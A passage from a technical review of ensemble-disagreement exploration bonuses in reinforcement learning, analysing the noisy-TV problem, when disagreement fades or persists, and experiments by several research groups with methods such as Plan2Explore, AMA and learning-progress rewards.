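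Noisy transitions need more samples to reach this accuracy. In simple simulated environments with uneven noise, Tarbouriech and colleagues found that an agent that gave more weight to noisy transitions learned a better model from small samples than one that tried to cover all transitions evenly. A robot that will later cross gravel may need many practice runs to learn how far it slips on average.

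But the same paper warns that a single noisy and uninteresting transition, such as a TV showing static, may take up most of the agent's time. Estimating the average brightness of the static to within 0.02 instead of 0.2 won't help the agent do anything else. The agent can't tell from the variance alone whether a more precise mean will ever be useful.

The guarantee also applies only partly to the disagreement bonus. It concerns errors in probabilities, so a coin flip between two almost identical images counts as much as one between a black image and a white one. The bonus, however, grows with the difference between the images. Multiplying the feature that represents the screen by 10 raises its noise variance and its bonus 100-fold, so the agent spends even more time at the screen, although the problem hasn't changed.

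Tarbouriech and colleagues consider measuring the model's error by KL divergence but reject it because it leads to nearly uniform sampling. The Gaussian case shows why. If two predictions have the same noise variance $s$ and their means differ by a squared error of $s/n$, the divergence between them is

$$\frac{s/n}{2s} = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

The noise cancels, as it did in the information gain. Uniform sampling helps an agent that would otherwise spend most of its time at the screen, though it is worse for someone who needs to estimate every mean to the same absolute precision.

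Noisy visits are even harder to justify when the agent can learn the same thing in several places. *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (2018) recommends that a learner searching for the maximum of an unknown function generally prefer actions with less noise, because they lead to a better estimate. Suppose a robot can measure its wheel friction with either of two sensors, one with $s = 0.01$ and the other with $s = 4$. One reading from the quiet sensor gives as much information as 400 from the noisy one. Information gain is therefore higher for the quiet sensor, but the disagreement bonus is the same for both, because the members disagree about the same unknown friction.

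### What the argument guarantees

Under the four premises, the bonus for a noisy transition eventually falls below any positive level $b$. If the agent repeats a single transition and the ensemble members are bootstrapped, this takes about $s/b$ visits. For example, an agent that gives the bonus a weight of 1 would come to prefer an outside reward of 0.01 elsewhere to the screen with $s = 4$ after about 400 visits to the screen. It would come to prefer an unexplored room with a disagreement of 0.02 after about 200 visits. An agent that followed prediction error would never switch to either, because its bonus at the screen stays near 4.

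The guarantee is weaker for an agent that has no outside reward and nowhere new to go. The bonuses then fall everywhere at once, and only their relative sizes affect its choices. In the example with 100 places, the agent still spends 80% of its time at the screen after ten million visits. By then it has also visited each quiet transition about 20,000 times, so it still learns about the rest of the environment, but about five times slower than it would without the screen.

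## What happened when these agents were tested on noise?

The calculations above assume that an agent meets the same transition again and again. Agents with cameras rarely do, and they also choose where to go next, so whether noise distracts them is a matter for experiments. How much an experiment can show depends on three things:

- Does the noise differ between states? Equal noise raises the average prediction error by the same amount everywhere, so it makes no place more attractive than another.
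- Can the agent trigger the noise? If it can't, it has no way to collect the bonus more often.
- Do the random observations return as inputs? The models first have to predict the image on a noisy TV, and then have to predict what comes after it. If every image is new, they may disagree about the next step.

### Does the bonus fade?

In their simplest test, Pathak and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each episode lasts one step. The agent sees a random image of a 0 or a 1. After a 0 it always sees another 0, and after a 1 it sees a random digit from 2 to 9, which is much harder to predict. Once the agent has seen enough examples, a good bonus should be the same for 0 and 1, because it has nothing left to learn about either.

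The researchers measured the bonuses on MNIST's test images as the agent gained experience. Prediction error stayed higher for 1s than for 0s even after training converged, while disagreement fell to almost zero for both. The paper doesn't state how many runs this result is based on.

MNIST's test images are separate from its training images, so the result supports the idea that agreement about noisy outcomes carries over to similar inputs. But the experiment tests only the reward, because the agent doesn't choose what to look at and the episode ends before a random digit can become an input.

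Two bonuses can also differ by a large factor when both are close to zero. Suppose the models predict eight features, one for each digit from 2 to 9, with a value of 1 for the digit that appears and 0 for the others. After a 1, each feature has a variance of $\tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac78 \approx 0.109$, so the total noise variance is 0.875. Suppose the variance after a 0 is 100 times smaller. After 10,000 visits to each, the formula $s/n$ gives a disagreement of about 0.00009 for 1s and 0.0000009 for 0s. Both would look like zero on a graph, but an agent with no other reward would still prefer the 1s.

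Bai, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a variant in which a 0 always leads to a 1, and a 1 leads to a random other digit. They object that an ordinary network can only predict a blurred average of the possible digits. Similarly, if one road to a goal runs left and another runs right, it will predict a path down the middle. Such averaging is a problem for an agent that needs realistic predictions, but the disagreement bonus can still fade, because all the ensemble members can learn to predict the same blurred digit.

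### Noise that is nearly everywhere

Atari games are almost deterministic, so Pathak and colleagues also tested their agents with "sticky" actions. At each step, the game either carries out the agent's chosen action or repeats the previous one, with equal probability according to the paper. Agents rewarded for disagreement outperformed those using the earlier methods. In Pong, they improved slightly more slowly at first than agents using prediction error with random features, but eventually reached a higher score. Pathak and colleagues again don't report the number of runs.

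Sticky actions make some choices noisier than others. Suppose a feature is 1 if the game carries out "left" and 0 if it carries out "right". The feature is certain if the agent repeats its last action, but has a variance of 0.25 if the agent switches. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore has a reason to keep switching. It can do that almost anywhere, whereas a noisy TV would keep it in one place, so it may still see much of the game.

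A good score on Atari games with sticky actions is weak evidence that an agent ignores noise, because an agent can apparently explore these games well without doing so. Bai and colleagues propose a bonus that is an upper bound on $-\log p$, the surprise of the transition, under a model that can represent several possible outcomes. Even with a perfect model, a bonus of this kind stays high for random outcomes. They still report that it outperformed several other bonuses based on dynamics models, in experiments that included Atari with sticky actions.

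The continuous experiments on MAX are an even weaker test. Shyam and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the states in Ant Maze and Half Cheetah, at the same setting of 0.02 throughout. The agent couldn't trigger or avoid this noise. They attribute the prediction-error agent's poor performance to the noise, but they report no comparison without it. The prediction-error agent also didn't plan, and an agent that used MAX's reward without planning did worse than MAX too.

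Noise that is equal everywhere can still slow an agent down by making its prediction-error bonus fluctuate. If the noise variance is $s$, the squared error of a perfect prediction has a standard deviation of about $1.4s$. With $s = 0.02$, that is 0.028, so an agent needs at least 800 visits before the uncertainty in its average bonus falls to 0.001. Until then, differences smaller than 0.001 between places are hard to detect. Disagreement doesn't have this problem because its formula doesn't include the observed outcome.

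MAX explored noticeably better than an agent that planned the same way but was rewarded for the variance of the states it reached on its imagined paths. This variance includes the noise as well as the disagreement between models. Shyam and colleagues credit both the way MAX samples its paths and the way it evaluates them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out the noise.

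### Noise that the agent can seek out

#### A trap at the end of a chain

Shyam and colleagues added a trap to the 50-state chain on which they had tested MAX. Whatever the agent does in the leftmost state, it has an equal chance of staying there or moving one place to the right. The agent starts each episode next to this trap. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly than without the trap. The paper reports the median of five runs and shows no other method on the chain with the trap.

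This should have been an easy case because the trap has only two outcomes, and both are states the agent sees repeatedly. The three models also trained on the same data without bootstrapping, so if they had been tables trained to convergence, they would have agreed about the trap from the first visit.

The models were neural networks, though, and they did disagree. Shyam and colleagues explain in the appendix that the models had trained on different outcomes for the same input, so their predictions were sensitive to the samples they had seen. This conflicts with the paper's main argument that noise confuses all the models in the same way. The disagreement drew exploration toward the trap and away from the unexplored states on the right.

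Even slight disagreement can add up over repeated visits. If the three models put the probability of staying in the trap at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the expected information gain is only about 0.02 bits per visit. But MAX adds up the gain from every visit, and an agent that always steps back into the trap spends two-thirds of its time there, so the total over 50 steps is about 0.65 bits. If two models are certain that an untried action leads left and the third is certain that it leads right, the expected gain from trying it is 0.92 bits, but the agent must first reach the state where it can take that action.

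The planner probably made the slowdown worse. MAX evaluated possible plans partly by trying out random action sequences, which seldom get far along a 50-state chain. A more thorough search might have found the larger rewards on the right more often.

#### A TV in a maze

The 2019 disagreement paper by Pathak and colleagues contains one test in which an agent can choose to watch a TV. The test uses a maze that Burda and colleagues proposed, built in the Unity game engine and copied from an earlier maze in VizDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. Each episode can start anywhere in the maze, and the agent earns both its exploration bonus and an outside reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. In one version, the agent can press a button that puts a random image on the TV.

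Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the TV, but disagreement did better with it. This is the paper's most demanding test because the noise differs between places, the agent can trigger it, and the random images become inputs to the models. However, the test compares disagreement with only one other method, and the paper doesn't state the number of runs.

The outside reward also makes the TV easier to leave, because the bonus there fades while the reward for reaching the goal stays at 1. An agent that explores only for the bonus has no such constant reward.

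#### TVs without an outside reward

Plan2Explore's original experiments provide little evidence about how the agent handles noise. Sekar and colleagues selected their main tasks for properties such as sparse rewards, unstable balance and the need to plan far ahead. They cite the 2019 paper by Pathak and colleagues for the claim that disagreement falls to zero even in random environments.

Joseph and colleagues tested Plan2Explore in 2026, along with their own method, CIG, and five others. All seven used the same kind of world model, and none received an outside reward. The researchers ran each method five times on three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds, with and without a noisy TV. They counted the episodes in which the agent happened to solve the task while exploring.

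In two of the tasks, the floor served as the TV. Whenever the agent used its "drop" action, all the floor it could see changed to random colours. In the third task, the agent had to find a green floor tile in the last of seven rooms, so the researchers left the floor unchanged and added an orb that changed colour. Dropping had no other effect in these tasks, so an agent could keep changing the colours without getting any closer to the goal.

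With the TV, five of the seven methods had almost no successes on any of the three tasks:

- ICM, the prediction-error bonus, whose features keep noise that the agent causes.
- RND, which rewards unfamiliar observations.
- APT, which had been the best method in the clean maze with blocked doors.
- E3B, which rewards states unlike those earlier in the same episode.
- A combination of E3B and ensemble disagreement.

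Plan2Explore and CIG continued to succeed throughout training, and CIG was ahead on every task. The paper plots the success counts as curves but doesn't give totals or the number of successes either method lost because of the TV. CIG also led Plan2Explore on the clean tasks, so its lead with the TV doesn't by itself mean that it handles noise better.

These results are the best evidence that disagreement helps an agent resist a noisy TV, because the alternatives failed with the same world model and the agents had no external goal to draw them away from the TV. Joseph and colleagues go further and call Plan2Explore and CIG "immune to the distractor by construction", but some of their other results don't fit this claim.

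In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze whose walls change colour whenever one of the robot's action values passes a threshold. Plan2Explore covered less of the maze with this distraction than without it, but still more than the methods that didn't use an ensemble. CIG covered almost as much with the distraction as without it. The predictions of Plan2Explore's ensemble may have kept disagreeing about the colours, which would have attracted the robot to them. Alternatively, the changing walls may have made it harder for the world model to learn where the robot was, which could have reduced exploration even if the colours didn't attract the robot.

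CIG could have an advantage here because it gives less reward for repeating the same disagreement along an imagined path. How much this helps depends on its noise term $c$. If every colour change produces the same pattern of disagreement and that disagreement equals $c$, the fifteenth change earns about 9% as much reward as the first, leaving out the constant $\ln c$ that every step receives. If the disagreement is only 1% of $c$, the fifteenth still earns 88% as much. Joseph and colleagues prove that the correction becomes negligible when disagreement is small compared with the noise, so it would do little to reduce the reward from a TV on which the models already nearly agree.

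The failure of the combined bonus also casts doubt on whether disagreement is completely immune to noise. This method multiplies disagreement by the E3B bonus, so the combined bonus at the TV would be zero if disagreement there were zero. But if disagreement is only small, a large E3B bonus can make up for it. For example, a disagreement of 0.01 and an E3B bonus of 10 give 0.1, more than the 0.05 from a disagreement of 0.05 and an E3B bonus of 1. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the combination also did worse than Plan2Explore on two of the three clean tasks.

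The last test used a puzzle with nine buttons, in which pressing the centre button changed the colours of the robot arm. Plan2Explore and CIG kept most of their coverage, but so did RND, which suggests that the colour changes didn't distract the agents much. The combination of E3B and disagreement did better with the noise than without it, and the researchers have no clear explanation.

Even the clean MiniGrid tasks contain some irreducible noise. Their layouts change every episode, so an agent can't know in advance what is behind a closed door, however long it trains. A bonus that ignored this noise completely would eventually stop rewarding the agent for opening a door just to see what was there, and the agent might then explore these rooms less. The number of successes is therefore an imperfect measure of how well an ensemble ignores noise.

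### Conditions that remain untested

The table compares the designs of these experiments.

| Test | Noise differs between states? | Agent can trigger it? | Random observations return as inputs? | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy MNIST | yes | no | no | not stated |
| Atari with sticky actions | somewhat | yes, by switching actions | yes | not stated |
| Ant Maze and Half Cheetah with Gaussian noise | no | no | yes | 8 |
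| Chain with a trap | yes | yes | yes, but only two familiar states | 5 |
| Unity maze with a TV | yes | yes | yes | not stated |
| MiniGrid, AntMaze and button puzzle with a TV | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

None of these experiments tests a bootstrapped ensemble on a controllable TV without an outside reward. Pathak and colleagues used bootstrapping, but their maze rewarded reaching a goal. Joseph and colleagues trained all five ensemble members on the same data and varied only their starting weights. Sharing data may reduce the disagreement that noise causes, so Plan2Explore's success in MiniGrid might not carry over to an ensemble whose members each train on their own resample of the data.

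The experiments also don't vary the strength of the noise at a TV. If bootstrapped disagreement follows the $s/n$ rule, an agent that explores for the bonus alone should visit noisy places in proportion to their variance. Doubling the range of brightness on a screen would quadruple its variance, so the agent should visit it four times as often relative to everywhere else. Testing this directly would require counting how often the agent changes the channel and measuring how much the models still disagree about the result, instead of relying on success counts and maze coverage.

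Caron and colleagues varied the noise between states in their 2025 Mountain Car experiment. But their agents sought either expected information gain or the entropy of the prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that seeks the variance of the members' means would behave.

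## When does an ensemble stay attracted to noise?

Disagreement about a noisy transition falls as $s/n$ only if the agent keeps meeting the same transition, its dataset keeps growing, and every ensemble member converges on the same mean. In practice, one of these conditions often fails, and the bonus for noise can then stay high. In experiments, an ensemble failed on a TV that produces new random images. The other cases below come from calculations on simple models, and the size of these effects in real agents is unknown.

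### A constant learning rate

The $s/n$ rate assumes that each member predicts the average of all its data. A neural network usually learns in small steps instead. In the update rule given earlier, each new outcome $y$ moves the prediction $m$ a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it. Recent outcomes then count for more than old ones, and the prediction never settles. Suppose each member sees its own independent outcomes with noise variance $s$. Every step multiplies the variance $V$ of the prediction by $(1-\eta)^2$ and adds $\eta^2 s$. The variance stops changing when

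$$V = (1-\eta)^2 V + \eta^2 s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\eta s}{2-\eta}.$$

For $\eta = 0.01$ and $s = 4$, this is about 0.020. An average of 199 outcomes has the same variance, so the ensemble behaves as if it had stopped learning after about 200 samples, however long the agent watches the screen.

Under the $s/n$ rate, an agent would leave this screen after about 200 visits for an unexplored room with a disagreement of 0.02. With the constant learning rate, the average bonus at the screen never falls below 0.0201, so the agent has no reason to leave.

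The floor also matters to an agent that explores for the bonus alone. A quiet transition with $s = 0.01$ has a floor of 0.00005. If its disagreement starts at 1, it falls below the screen's floor after just under 200 visits. Once every quiet transition has reached that point, an agent that always seeks the highest disagreement stays at the screen permanently. In the earlier example with 99 quiet transitions, the same agent would spend 80% of its time there under the $s/n$ rate.

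Setting $\eta = 1/n$ turns $m$ into an ordinary average and restores the $s/n$ rate. But if the learning rate shrinks for the whole network, the members will learn slowly about a room that the agent discovers late. Averaging several outcomes of the same transition in each step also lowers the floor, in proportion to the number of outcomes.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, by Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), includes a small test that shows this floor can be easy to miss. An agent chose between a region where a function followed a smooth curve and another where its values were random. The ensemble's disagreement fell over time in both. But the networks used a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 32 samples, and the noise had a variance of 1, so the formula gives a floor of about 0.0000016, far too low to see on a graph.

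#### Shared batches

If all members train on the same batches, the outcome $y$ cancels from the difference between them and the floor disappears. This also removes the useful disagreement that comes from training on different data. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2022) lists bootstrapping among several ways to keep an ensemble diverse, along with varying the loss functions and network designs. When members share both batches and network design, little except their starting weights keeps them diverse.

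Plan2Explore therefore has a floor if each ensemble member receives the data in its own order, as its paper describes, but not if the code sends every batch to all five members. Sekar and colleagues offer their original code and point to a newer version built on DreamerV2, so anyone who tests the agent on noise should check what the members receive in the version they use.

### A replay buffer of fixed size

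Many agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that deletes the oldest when full, so the number of useful samples $n$ cannot exceed the number in the buffer.

Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 transitions and the members retrain on it from scratch each round. In the example with one noisy screen and 99 quiet transitions, an agent that equalises disagreement fills the buffer with about 8,000 samples of the screen and 20 of each quiet transition. Disagreement is then about 0.0005 everywhere, and it stays at that level even after ten million visits because every new sample displaces an old one. The agent also learns less about the quiet transitions, because samples of the screen take up 80% of the buffer.

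Members that keep their weights between rounds may retain the effects of deleted data for longer. A larger buffer lowers the floor, but a million $64 \times 64$ colour images take up about 12 gigabytes even at one byte per number.

### Random images as inputs

When every image on a TV is new, the members have to extrapolate to predict what follows it, and they may disagree each time.

A linear model shows how slowly this disagreement can fade. Suppose each member predicts one number from an $84 \times 84$ image, using one weight for each of the 7,056 pixels. Training on 1,000 random images can determine the weights in at most 1,000 independent directions. Gradient descent leaves each member's starting weights unchanged in the other 6,056. On a new image with independent random pixels, the members therefore keep about 86% of their original disagreement, even if what follows each image is not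 random. The same problem applies to neural networks, though they may generalise better or worse than the linear model.

#### Tests with an ensemble

The clearest failures appear in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022), an expanded version of the 2021 study. The researchers gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders a "noisy TV", an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. The agents' only reward was the exploration bonus, and each method had five runs. The ensemble's bonus was the variance of its predictions, as in the 2019 disagreement method. With the TV present, the ensemble did significantly worse in both games than the researchers' own method, which subtracts predicted noise from the prediction error. In Mario, it did considerably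 worse still when the TV showed random pixels instead of photographs.

The linear model suggests why. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so photographs vary mostly in a limited number of directions, and the ensemble members need fewer examples to agree about them. Photographs from a fixed collection also repeat, whereas images of independent random pixels almost never do.

The same ensemble resisted a noisy TV in MiniGrid mazes with four and six rooms, where a useless "done" action replaced about half of the observation with random values. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that ensembles break down when a trap contains a large number of novel states. That can't be the whole explanation, because random values across half of a MiniGrid observation also allow far more combinations than an agent could see. The MiniGrid test also differed in that the agents received an outside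 reward, their observations were much smaller than a video frame, and the rest of each observation remained accurate.

Hou and colleagues later ran a test in Mountain Car, where the agent observes only the car's position and speed. They added a second action value, and whenever it was above zero, the car froze and the agent saw two random numbers. The table shows the percentage of position and speed combinations that each method reached, averaged over five runs, with the paper's measure of spread.

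| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Learning progress | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Prediction error with action-inferring features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

The ensemble lost a third of its coverage but still reached almost five times as many combinations as the prediction-error agent at the bottom of the table. Learning progress, the method Hou and colleagues propose, had the highest average with noise, but its six-point lead is small compared with the spread between runs.

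The ensemble could have lost even if its members had stopped disagreeing. The noise freezes the car, so an agent that chose the extra action value at random would waste about half its steps. A random observation also hides where the car is, so the agent can't tell which action would help it explore.

### Features that change during training

Plan2Explore trains its ensemble members to predict features from an encoder that is still being trained, so their targets change, whereas the 2019 method keeps its features fixed.

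Tabular members that train on the same batches all follow a moving target at the same speed, so its movement doesn't make them disagree. But suppose the target jumps by 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and one of two members has had five updates since the jump while the other has had ten. The first is still 0.59 away from the new target and the second 0.35, so they are 0.24 apart although nothing in the environment has changed. If the encoder later doubles the scale of its features, any disagreement that remains becomes four times as large.

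An encoder trained to help reconstruct every image may keep adjusting to a TV's new random frames long after it has settled on the rest of the environment. The TV would then attract the agent even if the ensemble members predicted means correctly. Fixed features remove this source of attraction, but they can't learn to leave out irrelevant details, so the members still have to predict the static.

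### Members that settle on different outcomes

Members trained on something other than squared error may each predict just one of several possible outcomes. Suppose a ball rolls to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and each of five members learns to predict one of these, chosen at random. The probability that all five agree is only $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. Otherwise they keep disagreeing however much data they get, because each prediction fits half of it. The expected disagreement is 1, the full variance of the outcome, so disagreement is no better here than a prediction-error bonus.

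Absolute error can cause a similar split. A member that minimises absolute error predicts the median, which for a coin coded as 0 or 1 is the more common result. With bootstrapping, some members' samples of a fair coin contain more heads and others more tails. After $n$ flips, the observed share of heads differs from one half by a random amount of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and resampling adds another random amount of the same size. Both shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so the members remain about as likely to split. Their expected disagreement approaches $1/6$, two-thirds of the coin's variance of 0.25. If the coin is noticeably biased, all the members eventually predict the more likely side.

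The mistake can also come from how a program compares the members. If it compares a random sample from each member's prediction instead of the mean predictions, the samples will differ half the time even with two perfect models of a fair coin.

### Imagined states that never occur

An agent that plans inside a world model can seek a disagreement bonus for a state that never occurs. Suppose pressing a button displays a random digit, and the world model has learned to predict a blurred average of all the digits. The ensemble has trained only on sharp digits, so its members may disagree strongly about what follows the blurred one. The agent presses the button to get the bonus for this disagreement and sees a sharp 7. Its models train on the 7, but the blurred digit never enters the data, so the members may go on disagreeing about it.

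If the outcome were predictable, the agent would usually correct such a mistake through experience. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that a door is open, walking into the door corrects the model, and the planner stops using routes through it. Observing a random digit doesn't correct the mistake, because the blurred average remains the best single prediction.

This affects planning agents such as Plan2Explore more than the 2019 method with PPO, which calculates its bonus for transitions the agent has experienced. A world model that generates sharp alternatives instead of averages would reduce the problem. Comparing the bonus the agent predicted with the bonus it then collected would show whether the problem occurs.

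### Dividing disagreement by the noise

The formula for information gain, $\tfrac12\ln(1+v/s)$, suggests dividing the disagreement $v$ by an estimate of the noise variance $s$. This works well where disagreement is proportional to the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01, the floor becomes

$$\frac{v}{s} = \frac{\eta}{2-\eta} \approx 0.005$$

for the noisy screen and the quiet transition alike. The floor remains, but it no longer makes the screen more attractive. With a full replay buffer, the ratio is $1/n$, so the agent prefers whichever transition has fewer samples.

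Dividing the disagreement by the noise helps less with the other failures. If five members have each converged at random to −1 or 1, the expected ratio stays at 1 however much data they have. On new random images, the disagreement comes from extrapolation, so the division doesn't make it fade.

Division also makes the bonus sensitive to small errors in the estimated variance. After a few identical outcomes, the estimate is zero and the ratio is undefined. A lower limit on the estimate prevents this, but if the limit is too low, the agent may spend its time on tiny errors in nearly deterministic transitions. Shyam and colleagues muted the predicted variances in MAX because of the same concern.

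Caron and colleagues' Mountain Car results favour information gain over entropy, but they leave the benefit of dividing disagreement by the noise untested.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues do without an ensemble. Their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) has one network that predicts both the next observation and the noise variance $\hat s$ around it. For a single feature with squared error $e^2$, the bonus is

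$$r = e^2 - w\,\hat s,$$

where $w$ sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. If the network correctly predicts a variance of 4 for a noisy screen and $w = 1$, the average squared error is also 4 and the average bonus is zero.

The network learns $\hat s$ by minimising

$$\frac{e^2}{\hat s} + \kappa \ln \hat s .$$

The first term discourages it from predicting too little noise and the second from predicting too much. On average, the loss is lowest when

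$$\hat s = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}{\kappa}.$$

For $\kappa = 1$, $\hat s$ is therefore the whole expected error, including any part that more learning could remove. Suppose a transition has no noise, but the network's prediction is still wrong by 2. If its variance estimate matches the squared error, $\hat s$ is 4 and the bonus is zero, even though more learning could reduce the error. The bonus mostly rewards errors that the variance estimate doesn't yet account for. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction may remove more than the noise, and that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places.

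#### Results and tuning

In its developers' own tests, AMA explored MiniGrid almost as well with the TV as without it, whereas ordinary prediction error largely failed. In Mario and Space Invaders, AMA was the best method with the TV. Without the TV, it did nearly as well as ordinary prediction error on pixels but worse than random network distillation and the action-inferring features.

They also found a natural noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist, where banks reappear in random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent rewarded for prediction error learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite. In the 2021 version of the study, Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that this loop earned a high game score even though the agent explored less of the maze, so game score can be a misleading measure of exploration. The same agent stopped looping when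 they added AMA's subtraction.

The method can require careful tuning. In MiniGrid with the TV, the agent reached 92 new states with $\kappa = 0.1$ but only 5 with $\kappa = 1$. One possible reason is that negative bonuses in MiniGrid were set to zero. Noise produces errors both above and below their average, and removing the negative differences stops them from cancelling the positive ones. For one feature with Gaussian noise and $w = 1$, this leaves an average bonus of 48% of the noise variance when $\kappa = 1$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the network predicts ten times the true variance, and the average bonus falls to 0.3% of the noise variance.

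In the games, the researchers kept negative bonuses and used $w = 2$ with $\kappa = 1$. The average bonus for familiar noise is then negative, so the agent has a reason to avoid the TV. This could also keep it away from a noisy place it needs to cross or understand.

AMA did much worse in Hou and colleagues' Mountain Car test, falling well behind the ensemble with and without noise. The two studies used different environments and code, so they don't establish which method is better in general.

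### Rewarding learning progress

Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), builds on Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. It uses a dynamics model and a second network that predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

$$r = g(x_t, a_t) - \ln e^2,$$

where $e^2$ is now the current mean squared error over all features and $g$ is the second network's estimate of the earlier logarithmic error. If an update reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the model can't improve its prediction of a random image, the average bonus is zero.

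In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 possible states, where one of the agent's actions brought up a random photograph, LPM reached 1,340 states on average over ten runs, more than any other method tested. In a version of the noisy MNIST task, its bonus reached zero for both kinds of transition after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for AMA. Until then, AMA gave the two transitions different bonuses, so an agent could temporarily prefer the noisy one. Hou and colleagues say that methods based on uncertainty eventually escape noise but waste many samples first. The MNIST experiment doesn't test this for ensembles, because it compared LPM only with AMA and a method based on similarity between states.

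Under assumptions that include Gaussian noise of constant variance, Hou and colleagues prove that LPM's ideal reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that the two reach zero together. These results don't show that the reward ranks actions correctly, because the reward for an action with little information gain could be far above its lower bound.

The logarithm also gives the same reward, 0.69, for halving an error from 0.000002 to 0.000001 as for halving it from 0.4 to 0.2. An agent may therefore keep returning to a predictable transition as long as its model keeps making proportional improvements, however small the remaining error.

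Random outcomes also make individual bonuses fluctuate around zero. For a perfect model of two features with independent Gaussian noise, the bonus has a standard deviation of about 1.3, almost twice the bonus for halving an error. For a colour image of $160 \times 120$ pixels with independent noise in every value, the standard deviation is about 0.006, because the random errors largely average out.

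The main disadvantage of LPM compared with disagreement is that it is reactive, like prediction error, because the agent can only measure progress on transitions it has already tried.

### Measuring disagreement about value

Another approach is to ignore noise that doesn't affect the agent's task. Filos and colleagues compare several estimates of a state's value, the total future reward the agent expects from it. One estimate comes directly from a learned value function. The others use a single world model to look one or more steps ahead before applying the same value function. If random images on a TV don't affect future reward, they shouldn't affect any of these estimates.

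Filos and colleagues argue that this makes their measure robust to irrelevant noise, unlike an ensemble of dynamics models, but their exploration tests don't include a noisy TV. On a simulated walking task that gave no reward for poor attempts, an agent using their measure scored 330 out of 1,000, compared with 210 for one using an ensemble of models, in three runs each.

The method also requires a task that provides outside reward. Until the agent finds some, its estimates may all agree on a value of zero for every state, including states it has never visited.

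## Do the models really disagree where the agent has no data?

A disagreement bonus also has to be high in places the agent has never visited. Data from the environment only make the members' predictions more alike, so where there are no data, the size of the disagreement depends on how the programmer set up the training.

### Where the differences come from

Ensemble members can differ in their initial weights, bootstrap samples, training batch order and architecture. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that most ensembles of neural networks rely on random initial weights and random batches.

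Bootstrapping alone doesn't make the ensemble members disagree where the agent has no data. Suppose each member is a table with one entry per action, every entry starts at 0, and each member trains on its own bootstrap sample. An action the agent has never tried appears in no sample, so all members still predict 0 for it and they don't disagree. The members disagree somewhat about actions with noisy outcomes, so an agent that follows the bonus keeps repeating those and never tries the new one. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out more generally that bootstrapping has no mechanism for uncertainty that doesn't come from the observed data. If the entries start at random values instead, the members disagree about the untried action, but only by the variance of those values.

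Neural networks generalise from one action to another, so members trained on different samples may also extrapolate differently, but there is little sign that this helps. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that bootstrapped ensembles of deep networks had no benefit over simpler baselines. The result held even when they adjusted for one suspected cause, that each bootstrap sample leaves out some of the training examples. Bootstrapping is a poor source of disagreement about places the agent hasn't visited, though it may still help the agent estimate a noisy mean in a place it has, as in the $s/n$ calculation.

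Differences in batch order and architecture are not closely tied to what the agent doesn't know, either. Five ensemble members with different architectures may extrapolate in five different ways, but replacing one architecture would change their disagreement even if the data stayed the same.

### The initial weights set the scale

Young gives an exact formula for linear models that have more weights than training examples. Each member predicts $f_w(x) = x^\top w$ and starts with random weights, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$. All members then fit the same noiseless data by gradient descent in very small steps. As in the earlier calculation for random images, training leaves the starting weights unchanged in directions that the inputs don't cover. The variance of the members' predictions for a new input $x$ is

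$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that is perpendicular to every training input.

We can check the formula with two weights. If the agent observes the outcome $y$ for the input $(1,0)$, training sets the first weight to $y$ in every member and doesn't change the second. For the input $(1,1)$, each member then predicts $y$ plus its own second weight. The variance of these predictions is 0.01 if $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1 if $\alpha = 1$. The agent has the same data in both cases, but its bonus is 100 times larger when $\alpha = 1$.

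The correct variance depends on how large the true weights are likely to be. If they come from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$, an exact Bayesian calculation gives $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Young checked the formula in a simulation with 60 dimensions, 20 training points and ensembles of 256 members. The formula's median error was 1.9% over a roughly 300-fold range of starting scales, which is about what random variation between 256 members would produce if each value is an average over the ten repeats. The ensemble matched the true uncertainty only where $\alpha$ equalled $\tau$. The simulation confirms the algebra for linear models, but deep networks also learn features, which the formula doesn't cover.

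#### Does the scale matter?

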